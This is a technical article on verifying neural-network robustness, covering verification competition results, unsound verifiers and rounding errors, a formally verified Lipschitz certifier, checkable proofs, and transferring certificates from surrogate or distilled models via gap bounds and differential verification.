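α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGG-16 instances but only 62% of the transformer instances, even though VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers. One reason is the set of perturbations allowed. Some VGG-16 instances allow changes to only one pixel, while others allow changes to the whole image. When only one pixel varies, most units' values barely change, so few units become unstable. In the transformer instances, every pixel value can change by up to 1/255, which is one brightness step in an ordinary digital image.

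The number of varying inputs also matters, because a verifier can split a low-dimensional input space directly. One benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five varying inputs, and the two leading tools solved 20 of its 21 instances. ACAS Xu also has five inputs. Its properties cover ranges of aircraft states instead of small changes to one input, and in the original tests, checks on some properties took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit per instance.

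Some operations are also harder to bound than ReLUs. Transformers contain several kinds of nonlinearity, and the traffic-sign benchmark uses networks that round values to +1 or −1. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign properties, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, increases the number of unstable neurons in a network without changing the function it computes, which makes the same property harder to prove.

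The designers selected the instances, so the percentages in the table are not certified accuracies. For the transformers, they removed images on which PGD succeeded and images that a method like CROWN could easily verify. Kaulen's benchmark of networks trained for certification covers whole test sets. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six convolutional networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of these networks.

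| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At ε = 2/255, the wider network has higher accuracy but lower certified accuracy. If every timeout were a robust image, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the narrower network, so these results don't determine which network is more robust. Increasing ε from 2/255 to 8/255 reduces the timeouts, probably because training for a larger ε makes a network easier to bound, but it also lowers accuracy by 26 percentage points.

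A surrogate is of little use for networks like ACAS Xu, since current tools verify the originals in seconds. It is more attractive for networks on which these tools time out.

### What the wrong answers reveal

The competition counts two kinds of error as wrong answers: a missing or invalid counterexample, and a claim to have proved a property that is false. Only the second makes a verifier unsound. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

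The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers check the submitted counterexample and, if it is valid, penalise every tool that claimed a proof. A false certificate therefore earns full points unless another tool refutes it, so a zero in the last column of the results table doesn't show that a tool is sound.

SobolBox shows how much this rule can miss. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the allowed range. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". Each one is a failed attack rather than a proof, but the competition credited the tool with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice.

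The results on the vision transformer benchmark raise a similar doubt. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN proved, and received the top score. Because scores are relative, this lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points. ACT's answers may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images on which attacks succeed, and Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

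Two benchmarks address this problem by using questions whose answers are known in advance. SAT ReLU encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas as networks, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. Four tools solved all 100, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one. On SoundnessBench, SuperSimple found none of the counterexamples hidden from PGD. α,β-CROWN found 45 and vibecheck found 39, while NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers. The organisers plan to explore using the known answers to judge such benchmarks in future contests.

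### Rounding errors

Verification theory treats a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, evaluated from left to right, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network can therefore compute different margins if they add the same numbers in different orders.

Rounding errors can make a verifier's bounds wrong. A verifier can avoid this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, which takes extra computation. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when run on a CPU, though in 2026 they entered it in competition on a machine with a GPU.

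Rounding also affects the deployed network, so a valid certificate for the real-valued function may not hold for the program that computes it, especially when the certified margin is tiny. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) use general software verification tools, which can reason about the floating-point operations in the network's code.

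The 2026 competition changed its rule on counterexamples for the same reason. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that satisfied the constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another earned points for a "counterexample" that only the tolerance allowed. Under the new rule, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any claimed proof. If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool still receives full points, but other tools lose no points.

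Suppose the small network from the first section had the constant 2.00005 instead of 2.5. Its smallest margin would be 0.00005, so the decision would be robust. A tool that submitted (1, 1) as a counterexample would still earn full points, as would a tool that proved robustness. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because the reference software also rounds.

### Flaws in a certifier

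A certifier by Leino and co-workers certifies a decision by comparing the margin with a Lipschitz bound. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three exploitable flaws in this certifier, described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*.

The most damaging flaw was a bug in how the certifier computed that bound for small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. The two changes largely cancel out, but the bound dropped sharply. The certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean distance of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 certified images, out of 10,000 test images.

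The second flaw was in the final comparison, which certified an input at any ε if all its class scores were equal. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent. The third was a rounding error that produced a Lipschitz constant of 0 for networks with tiny weights.

Even without these errors, the certifier's design was unsound. It estimated each layer's norm by the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer's matrix and its transpose to a vector and measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. In an extreme case, a matrix that doubles x1 and leaves x2 unchanged has norm 2, but if the method starts from (0, 1), it returns 1 however many steps it runs.

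Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, so the bound is safe to use after any number of steps. Each step multiplies the transpose of the current matrix by the matrix itself. After n steps, the bound is the 2ⁿ-th root of the resulting matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For the first layer of the small network, the bounds after zero to three steps are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, while the true norm is √2 ≈ 1.41.

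The new certifier is written in Dafny, a language whose tools check a program against a mathematical specification. The certifier calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. The proof covers the code itself, although it assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra.

The extra assurance made the bounds only slightly looser. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, the new certifier certified 95.74% of test images at a Euclidean distance of 0.3, and the old one certified 95.76%. Once the new certifier has computed the norms, it takes about 8 milliseconds to certify an output, whatever the size of the network. Computing the norms took 20 minutes for a Fashion-MNIST network and hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

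The verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues works only for fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and these need special training to keep their Lipschitz constants small. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was 35.95% at a perturbation distance of 0.141, while unverified certifiers reach 78.1% with more advanced networks. Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain.

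### Proofs that another program can check

A branch-and-bound tool can output a proof for a smaller, simpler program to check, which is much easier than verifying the full tool's code. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) use a version of Marabou that also produces proofs when no counterexample exists.

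Such a proof contains the verifier's search tree. Each leaf lists weights for combining its linear constraints into a contradiction, using Farkas's lemma. In the running example, the leaf with both neurons on has a margin of 2.5 − 2·x1. A counterexample would need x1 ≥ 1.25, and combining this with x1 ≤ 1 gives 0 ≥ 0.25. The checker confirms that the splits cover every case and that every leaf ends in a contradiction. The proof also contains lemmas that justify bounds the verifier derived from the ReLUs during the search.

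Most of these lemmas are unnecessary. Isac and colleagues trace back from the contradiction at each leaf and delete any lemma it does not use. They then look for contradictions that would still hold with looser bounds. If the verifier had derived a lemma tightening the bound on x1 in the example, the proof could drop it, because the original bound x1 ≤ 1 is enough.

The next table shows averages before and after applying their best method. Proof size is the number of leaves and lemmas.

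| Benchmark | Proof size | Verification time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 s | 66 → 8 s |
| MNIST, 7 layers of 250 units | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 s | 1,633 → 365 s |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 → 15.9 s | 5.9 → 1.0 s |

Before the reduction, checking a proof for the MNIST network took longer than finding it.

Memory was a bigger obstacle. With 16 GB and five hours per problem, the original version solved 123 of 180 ACAS Xu problems and ran out of memory on the other 57. Deleting unused lemmas raised the number solved to 151, and the rest timed out. The competition's leading tools solved every ACAS Xu instance in under two minutes, though they had faster hardware and did not have to produce proofs.

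One ACAS Xu problem failed at the proof-checking stage in some runs, and Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability in Marabou. Without a checker, the error would probably have gone unnoticed. The checker can also contain bugs, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues have developed a way to check Marabou's proofs that gives stronger independent guarantees. Even a checked proof applies to the real-valued network, not to the floating-point program that runs it. The competition's organisers aim to require proofs from every tool in the long term.

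## When a certificate for the surrogate covers the original network

A certificate for a surrogate also covers the original network if the surrogate's certified margin is larger than the gap between the two models. Let f be the margin of the original network, g the surrogate's margin for the same class y, and B the perturbation set. The argument has two premises:

1. The surrogate's margin g(x) is at least m at every x in B.
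2. The two margins differ by at most d at every x in B.

It follows that f(x) = g(x) − (g(x) − f(x)) ≥ m − d at every x in B. If m is greater than d, the original network is therefore robust on B.

A verifier for the surrogate supplies the first premise. The second premise, a bound on the gap, does not follow from a small average error. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that predicts the next 50 states of a simple dynamical system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, but the verifier found 29 points where the prediction was off by more than 0.1. The verifier also proved that the error stays within 0.1 on 99.03% of the domain, so a guarantee can still carry over to the original network for perturbation sets inside that part.

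Some methods bound the error in each class score instead of the error in the margin. If every score can be off by d, the margin can be off by 2d, because the surrogate's score may be too high for the correct class and too low for the closest competing class. Suppose the surrogate's scores are 3 and 2 and each can be off by 0.5. The network's scores could then both be 2.5, a tie, even though the surrogate's margin is 1. With such a bound, m has to exceed 2d.

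### How much tightness is lost

Let f* be the true minimum of f over B and g* the minimum of g. At every point g(x) ≥ f(x) − d ≥ f* − d, so g* is at least f* − d. Suppose the verifier's bound m falls short of g* by a slack s. The transferred bound is then

m − d = g* − s − d ≥ f* − 2d − s.

The transferred bound is therefore at most 2d + s below the true minimum. The surrogate's minimum may be up to d too low, and the transfer subtracts another d as a precaution.

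The slack is zero if the surrogate is a single decision tree or a network small enough for a complete verifier. The loss of tightness then depends only on the gap. A gap of 0.05 is enough to get within 0.1 of the true minimum. A decision with a true minimum margin of f* > 0 is certain to be certified once the gap is below f*/2. With an error of d in each class score, the loss can reach 4d. A smaller gap improves tightness but usually needs a larger surrogate, which takes longer to verify.

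### A surrogate for the small network

The running example has the margin f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the square from −1 to 1. A simpler surrogate ignores x2:

g(x) = 2.5 − 2·ReLU(x1).

The surrogate g has a minimum of 0.5, along the edge x1 = 1, which equals the minimum of f. The surrogate agrees with the network wherever |x2| ≤ |x1| and is too high by |x2| − |x1| elsewhere. The largest gap is 1, at (0, 1), where g is 2.5 and f is 1.5. The transferred bound is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is negative, so the proof fails.

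The argument fails because it combines the surrogate's lowest margin with its largest error, which occur at different places. Splitting the square at x1 = 0.6 and using a separate gap for each part fixes this.

| Part of the square | Minimum of g | Gap | Transferred bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| x1 ≤ 0.6 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| x1 ≥ 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both parts now have a positive bound, so the original decision is robust. Any split between 0.5 and 0.75 works.

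The same surrogate shows that the 2d limit cannot be improved in general. Since g is never below f, lowering g by 0.5 everywhere reduces the gap d from 1 to 0.5. It also lowers the minimum of g to 0, so the transferred bound is still −0.5. This bound is below the true minimum by 1, which is exactly 2d for the new gap.

### Transfer on the collision-avoidance networks

Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, tested this kind of transfer on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Each original network has six hidden layers of 50 units, and each surrogate has two layers of 10. The property requires the outputs to stay outside an unsafe set. They widened the unsafe set by d, rather than subtracting d from a margin, and checked that the surrogate's outputs stayed outside the wider set.

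For one property checked on 27 networks, the proof carried over from the surrogate to the original in 18 cases. The other nine remained undecided. Three of them violate the property, so no proof was possible, but the other six satisfy it. The size of the gap explains why the proof did not carry over for these six. The gap was between 0.037 and 0.184 for them, compared with at most 0.0254 for the 18 successes.

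Verifying the 27 surrogates took 13 seconds in total, compared with 2,238 seconds for the 27 originals. However, the nine undecided networks still need direct verification. These nine include the five slowest and account for 1,792 seconds, so the total falls by only about a fifth. These figures exclude the time needed to compute the gaps.

A surrogate can also help find counterexamples, and this needs no bound on the gap. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) describes a search for adversarial inputs to a pruned network, a copy with some weights deleted. The original network then runs on any input the search finds. If it also misclassifies that input, the counterexample is real. Otherwise, the original network may or may not be robust.

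### From trees to networks

A born-again tree copies a tree ensemble's decisions exactly, but a ReLU network generally has no such copy. The margin of the small network takes every value from 0.5 to 2.5, so a tree with a constant in each leaf, which takes only finitely many values, cannot match it exactly.

Copying only the decisions does not solve the problem. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 1.9 gives a decision boundary that follows the line x1 = 0.95 for most of its length but turns diagonally towards (0.9, 1) and (0.9, −1) near the right-hand corners. A finite set of axis-aligned boxes can approximate a diagonal line but cannot reproduce it.

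*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) proves that more general trees, whose splits can be slanted and whose leaves contain affine functions, can copy any feedforward ReLU network exactly. For the small network, the tree first tests whether x1 + x2 is positive and then whether x1 − x2 is. Its four leaves are the four triangles from the first section, each with its own formula.

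The tree has one leaf for each activation pattern, and Villani and McBurney acknowledge that finding and storing all the pieces is a challenge. Verifying the tree leaf by leaf means enumerating these patterns, which complete verifiers try to avoid. The tree can also be far larger than the network. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses the gradients of ReLU networks, which are constant on each activation region, to represent trees with slanted splits, and M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves this way.

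### How many leaves an approximate tree needs

An ordinary tree can still approximate a network if it has enough leaves. The simplest construction divides the square into a k × k grid and gives each cell the network's margin at its centre. Every point in a cell is within 1/k of the centre in each coordinate, and the product of layer norms gave a Lipschitz constant of 4 for the small network, so the tree's output differs from the network's margin by at most 4/k.

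The cells along the right-hand edge have the lowest leaf value, 0.5 + 2/k. The transferred bound is therefore 0.5 − 2/k, which is positive when k is at least 5. With k = 5, the tree has 25 leaves, a lowest value of 0.9 and a gap of at most 0.8, so the network's margin is at least 0.1.

An image from MNIST has 784 pixels. Dividing each pixel's range into five parts would give 5^784 leaves, or about 10^548.

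A tree can use larger leaves where the margin is high. In the example, ten leaves are enough if each has its own error bound:

- Two leaves cover x1 from −1 to 0.
- Three leaves cover x1 from 0 to 0.6.
- Five leaves cover x1 from 0.6 to 1, where the margin is lowest.

The leaves in each group divide the range of x2 equally, but the group along the right-hand edge is still as finely divided as before.

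For some functions, adaptive splitting does not reduce the number of leaves. One example is the function that returns four times the average of 784 inputs, each between −1 and 1, which also has a Lipschitz constant of 4. For a constant leaf to have an error of at most 0.8, the function must vary by at most 1.6 over the leaf, so the average length of the leaf's sides must be at most 0.4. For a given average, the product of the sides is largest when they are all equal, so no leaf has a volume above 0.4^784. The whole box has a volume of 2^784, so any tree with splits parallel to the axes needs at least 5^784 leaves.

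This function is affine, so the difficulty comes entirely from the type of tree. A tree with slanted splits perpendicular to the gradient would need only five constant leaves, and a single affine leaf would represent the function exactly.

Davydov, Kozynenko and Skorokhodov (2019), in *Optimal approximation order of piecewise constants on convex partitions*, describe how the error in approximating smooth functions of n variables depends on the shape of the cells. With N cells that are about equally wide in every direction, the error shrinks at best in proportion to N^(−1/n). With convex cells of any shape, it can shrink as fast as N^(−2/(n+1)). Halving the error then takes about 2^((n+1)/2) times as many cells instead of 2^n times as many, but for 784 inputs that is still a factor of about 10^118. The theorems don't cover ReLU networks, which have kinks, so the rates are only a rough guide.

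The leaf count also depends on the Lipschitz constant. In the example, the true constant for the ℓ∞ distance is 2. With that constant, a single leaf with value 2.5 and gap 2 would give the exact bound of 0.5. The grid tree uses 25 leaves only to compensate for a loose Lipschitz bound.

In *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) prove that deciding whether the Euclidean Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even for networks that only add up the outputs of one layer of ReLUs. The problem is hard even though these networks are convex and their minimum is therefore easy to find.

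### Is bounding the gap any easier than verifying the network?

The main objection to verification by distillation is that the gap depends on the original network, so bounding it may be as hard as verifying the network directly. For example, the surrogate with a single leaf of value 2.5 is trivial to verify, and the transferred bound is exact, but finding the gap of 2 requires knowing that the minimum of f is 0.5.

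The same is true of any network. If the surrogate is a constant c at least as large as the maximum of f, the gap is c − f* and the transferred bound is f*. A method that could compute every gap exactly could therefore verify every network exactly.

Approximating the gap is no easier in the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* proves that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, and the same applies to gaps. If we pass a network's output through one more ReLU and take the constant 0 as the surrogate, the gap is positive when the network can produce a positive output and zero otherwise. Approximating the gap within any multiplicative factor would therefore distinguish the two cases.

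The objection is correct about the worst case. A better surrogate cannot avoid it, because the three steps together are themselves a verifier. The method might still save work on particular problems, for three reasons.

A gap bound for the whole input domain can be reused for every perturbation set inside it and for other properties of the same outputs. Mathiesen and colleagues computed such a bound for a network with 4.2 million parameters that had learned the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three variables. The surrogate was a student network with about 67,000 parameters. Proving that no output differed by more than 0.6 took 89 hours on a desktop processor and involved 3.5 million boxes. If verifying the original network directly took 1,000 seconds per query, computing the bound would save time after about 320 queries, not counting the time to verify the student.

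However, a global gap can be much larger than a local one. In the running example, the surrogate g agrees with f on the whole perturbation set around (0.8, 0) with ε = 0.1, so the local gap is 0 and the transferred bound is 0.7, the true minimum there. The global gap of 1 lowers the bound to −0.3, so the proof fails. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that the error bound can vary by region, which would recover some of this loss.

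**Shared structure.** If the surrogate keeps part of the original network, that part may cancel when one margin is subtracted from the other. Suppose a surrogate for the small network keeps the first ReLU and replaces the second with a straight line:

h(x) = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2)/2.

The first ReLU cancels in f − h, which leaves 0.5 − |x1 − x2|/2. This lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.5, and finding it involves only one unit. But the minimum of h is 0, so the transferred bound is −0.5, no better than the bound from linear relaxation of the original network. Keeping both ReLUs in the surrogate would reduce the gap, but the surrogate would then be about as hard to verify as the original network.

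Checking a network one affine piece at a time takes polynomial time if the depth and the number of inputs are fixed. The difference between a network and its student is also a ReLU network, so the same method can compute the gap between them.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still take far too long. A network with n inputs and h hidden layers of w units has at most on the order of w^(hn) affine pieces. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, this bound is 50^30, or about 10^51. Depth matters too, since *Parameterized Hardness* shows that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited.

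The number of inputs alone does not determine the running time either. Mathiesen and colleagues took 95 seconds to certify a network that approximates a spacecraft model with seven variables, but 89 hours to certify the Lorenz network, which has only three. The spacecraft model is an explicit formula, while the Lorenz reference was itself a large network that the method had to relax at every step.

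### Gradient alignment as a transfer condition

Another approach is to train the student to match the teacher's gradients as well as its outputs, in the hope that the two models will behave alike near each training input. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, add a penalty for the difference between the student's and teacher's gradients of the classification loss with respect to the input.

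They state a theorem that if the teacher is robust within a distance δ of every input in the dataset, so is the student. It rests on two assumptions:

- The student is perfect, meaning that its total training loss is zero on every input in the dataset.
- Both models are affine throughout the region in which the teacher is robust.

If two affine functions have the same value and gradient at one point, they are equal everywhere. The proof is therefore meant to show that the gap is zero. A certificate for either network would then apply to the other, although the theorem covers only the transfer from teacher to student.

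The proof's assumptions are very strong. The first is that the training loss reaches zero, but this loss includes cross-entropy, which is zero only if the student gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1. That is impossible with finite scores. As the probability approaches 1, the gradient of the loss also vanishes, so matching gradients gives no information about the scores. The proof avoids this by taking the probability to be below 1, which contradicts the assumption of zero loss.

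The proof also has a gap when a model has three or more classes, because equal loss gradients do not imply equal score gradients. Suppose a teacher's scores never change and give the three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A student has the same scores at x0, but as the input moves in some direction, its second score rises and its third falls at the same rate. The two changes cancel in the student's loss gradient at x0, so that gradient matches the teacher's. The teacher is robust at any distance, but the student's second score eventually overtakes its first.

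The second assumption would make a surrogate unnecessary. If the network is affine over the whole perturbation set, a verifier can compute its minimum margin with a simple formula. Without this assumption, matching values and gradients at one point guarantees little about other points. For example, f and g both equal 2.5 and have zero gradient at (−0.5, 0), yet they differ by 1 at (0, 1).

Shao and colleagues also prove a bound that needs neither assumption. At any point within δ of x0, the losses of teacher and student differ by at most the sum of these terms:

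- the largest error of a linear approximation to the student's loss within distance δ
- the same quantity for the teacher
- the two losses at x0
- δ times the difference between the two gradients at x0.

In principle, this bound could extend a certificate from the student to the teacher. A cross-entropy loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means the correct class has a probability above one half, so the teacher's decision is correct if the student's worst loss plus the bound stays below 0.69. But finding the first two terms exactly means maximising over the perturbation set, which is again a verification problem. The measured values are also too large. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 4/255, the student's smallest reported linear-approximation error was 1.08, which alone exceeds 0.69.

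Gradient alignment makes students more robust in practice. Shao and colleagues distilled a robustly trained ImageNet teacher into a smaller student. At a distance of 0.003, on pixel values from 0 to 1, the student's accuracy under PGD was 1.5% with ordinary distillation and 37.5% with gradient alignment, compared with 59.4% for the teacher. Gradient alignment also lowered the student's accuracy on unaltered images from 66.3% to 54.2%.

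A student can also become more robust than its teacher. When Shao and colleagues used a vision transformer with ordinary training as the teacher, the student classified 25.0% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks, at the same distance of 0.003, compared with 6.0% for the teacher. The attack therefore succeeded against the teacher but not the student on at least 19% of the images. Any certificate for the student on those images would not hold for the teacher.

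## Computing the gap between two models

The largest difference between two models' outputs on sampled inputs is a lower bound on the gap between them. Transferring a certificate from one model to the other requires an upper bound that holds at every input in the perturbation set. Verifiers can compute such a bound by treating the two models as a single network.

### One network that runs both models

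Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, build the combined network layer by layer:

1. The first layer stacks the two models' weight matrices, so both models receive the same input.
2. Each later layer places the two weight matrices on the diagonal of a larger matrix and fills the rest with zeros, which keeps the two computations apart.
3. If one model has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged.
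4. A final layer subtracts one model's outputs from the other's.

The result is an ordinary ReLU network, so existing verifiers can bound its output. For the small network f and the surrogate g(x) = 2.5 − 2·ReLU(x1) from the previous section, the combined network computes

f(x) − g(x) = 2·ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

On the square from −1 to 1 this lies between −1 and 0, which matches the gap of 1 found earlier.

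The final layer can also compare margins directly. For each wrong class j, it subtracts the correct class's lead over j in one model from the same lead in the other. If the leads differ by at most d for every j, the margins differ by at most d. This avoids the doubled error that comes from bounding each score separately. A robustness certificate also needs only an upper bound on how far the surrogate's margin can exceed the other model's.

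### Same outputs, same decisions or a small difference

Two models are exactly equivalent if their outputs are identical on every input. They are top-1 equivalent if they always return the same class. They are equivalent within a tolerance d if no output differs by more than d on any input. Trained surrogates are almost never exactly equivalent to the original, so only the two weaker properties matter for them.

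Neither of the weaker properties, identical decisions and close scores, implies the other. Doubling all of a network's scores changes no decision but doubles every margin. Two models whose scores differ by only 0.001 can return different classes near a decision boundary.

If the two models make equal decisions throughout a perturbation set, robustness transfers from the surrogate to the original network without margins. However, once a verifier has shown that the surrogate returns the correct class everywhere in the set, proving equal decisions means proving that the original network does too, which is the original robustness problem. A proof for a much larger region would be reusable, but the two models' decision boundaries would have to coincide throughout that region, and training does not achieve this.

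Both properties are hard to check in the worst case. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, prove that checking whether two networks' outputs stay within a tolerance of each other is coNP-complete. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, prove the same for checking whether the networks make equal decisions.

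### Why separate bounds are loose

The simplest way to bound a gap is to compute each model's output range and subtract, but this bound can be loose even when the ranges are exact. For example, when the small network is compared with an exact copy of itself, both margins range from 0.5 to 2.5, so subtracting the ranges gives a bound of 2, while the true gap is 0. The bound is loose because subtracting the ranges ignores the fact that both models reach their extremes at the same inputs.

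Linear relaxation of the combined network also gives a bound of 2 for this pair, because it uses a separate triangle for each unit. At x = (0, 0), the units of the first copy can then output 1 each while the units of the second output 0. Branch and bound would eventually remove the error, but only by splitting units that contribute nothing to the difference.

### Following the difference through the layers

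Differential verification bounds the difference between matching neurons of two networks at every layer, in addition to computing the usual bounds on each network. Paulsen and co-workers introduced the idea in ReluDiff and refined it in NeuroDiff. Both tools bound each difference above and below by linear functions of the input.

Suppose rounding the small network's weights changes each weight of size 1 on x2 to size 0.9. The first unit's input is z = x1 + x2 in the original and z′ = x1 + 0.9·x2 in the rounded copy, and its outputs are r and r′ respectively. The table compares the two ways of bounding this pair over the square.

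| Quantity | Separate ranges, subtracted | Difference tracked directly |
|---|---|---|
| z − z′ | −3.9 to 3.9 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| r − r′ | −1.9 to 2 | −0.1 to 0.1 |

The last column follows from two steps. Before the ReLU, x1 cancels, leaving a difference of δ = 0.1·x2. The ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart, so r − r′ lies between 0 and δ.

To carry the result to later layers, a verifier needs linear bounds. For δ between −0.1 and 0.1, the formula that Fukuda and colleagues use gives

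δ/2 − 0.05 ≤ r − r′ ≤ δ/2 + 0.05.

The second pair of units has a difference of −0.1·x2 before the ReLU. When the verifier adds the bounds for both pairs, the δ terms cancel, and the two margins differ by at most 0.1. This bound is exact, since the gap reaches 0.1 at (0, 1). The lowest margin of the rounded copy is 0.5, so a certificate for the copy also shows that the original's margin is at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Subtracting the two models' separate ranges would have given a lower bound of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

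In a deeper network, the next layer multiplies the original's values h by weights W and the copy's values h′ by weights W′. The difference between the results is

W·(h − h′) + (W − W′)·h′,

plus any difference between the constants. The first term carries the existing difference forward, and the second adds the effect of the changed weights. Both stay small if the two networks have nearly the same weights.

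The 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues introduces VeryDiff, which represents these differences with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. VeryDiff computes one zonotope for each network and a third for their difference, which starts at zero because both networks receive the same input. When checking tolerances, VeryDiff had a median speed-up of more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons with other tools and 4.5-fold in the ninth. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, its median speed-up over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold.

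Tracking differences did not help VeryDiff prove that two networks choose the same class. A bound on the difference guarantees this only where one network's margin exceeds the bound, so VeryDiff still has to bound that margin. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose requiring the two networks to agree only where the reference network is confident. VeryDiff certified 327% more queries of this kind than α,β-CROWN did.

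### Two inputs instead of two networks

The same technique applies to global robustness, which compares one network's outputs on two nearby inputs. The weights are identical, so the term with W − W′ disappears, but the inputs can differ by up to ε in each coordinate instead of being equal. Researchers call this relational verification.

SABRE, Fukuda and colleagues' tool, adds branch and bound. It splits on the sign of the difference δ between two matching units, whereas most verifiers split on whether a single unit is on or off. In the example above, the linear bounds allow r − r′ to be as large as 0.05 when δ = 0, although the true value is 0. After the split, the verifier can use the bounds 0 and δ, which remove this error.

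SABRE chooses its splits by estimating how much each would tighten the final bound. On 817 problems, including ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it solved more instances in less time than methods that split individual units. SABRE is still incomplete because, even when the sign of every δ is known, r − r′ can lie anywhere between 0 and δ, depending on which of the two units are on. The method could extend to two networks with matching neurons, but each reported test uses a single network.

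### Near copies and freshly trained students

Differential verification depends on a correspondence between the neurons of the two networks. A rounded or pruned copy inherits this correspondence from the original, but there is no reason to expect the fifth unit of a student trained from scratch to compute the same quantity as the teacher's fifth unit, even if the two architectures match.

The surrogate g has a different architecture from f. Written as 2.5 − ReLU(2·x1), it has one unit where f has two, so a tool has to add a unit that always outputs 0 to pair the units. The differences before the ReLU are then x2 − x1 for the first pair and x1 − x2 for the second. Each can be as large as 2, and the linear bounds give a gap of at most 2, which is no better than subtracting the separate ranges of f and g.

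The right pairing of units would fix this. If we split g's unit into two copies of ReLU(x1), the differences are x2 and −x2, and the same formula gives the exact gap of 1. The pairing is obvious in a network with two units, but a trained student may have no good pairing.

Teuber and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly the advantage disappears. ReluDiff promptly verified ACAS Xu networks whose weights had been cut from 32 to 16 bits, which changed the average weight by about 0.00009. On retrained networks with the same architecture, where the weights differed by about 0.48 on average, ReluDiff was much slower than Teuber and colleagues' tool, NNEquiv, and timed out at small tolerances. It could not handle students with a different architecture.

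NNEquiv does not require the two networks to have matching neurons. It pushes a set of inputs through the first network and splits the set whenever a ReLU could be on or off, until the network is affine on each piece. It then pushes each piece through the second network in the same way. Both models are affine on the final pieces, so a linear program finds their largest difference. For f and g this gives six pieces, the four triangles of f with the top and bottom ones each cut in two at x1 = 0. The largest difference is again 1, at (0, 1).

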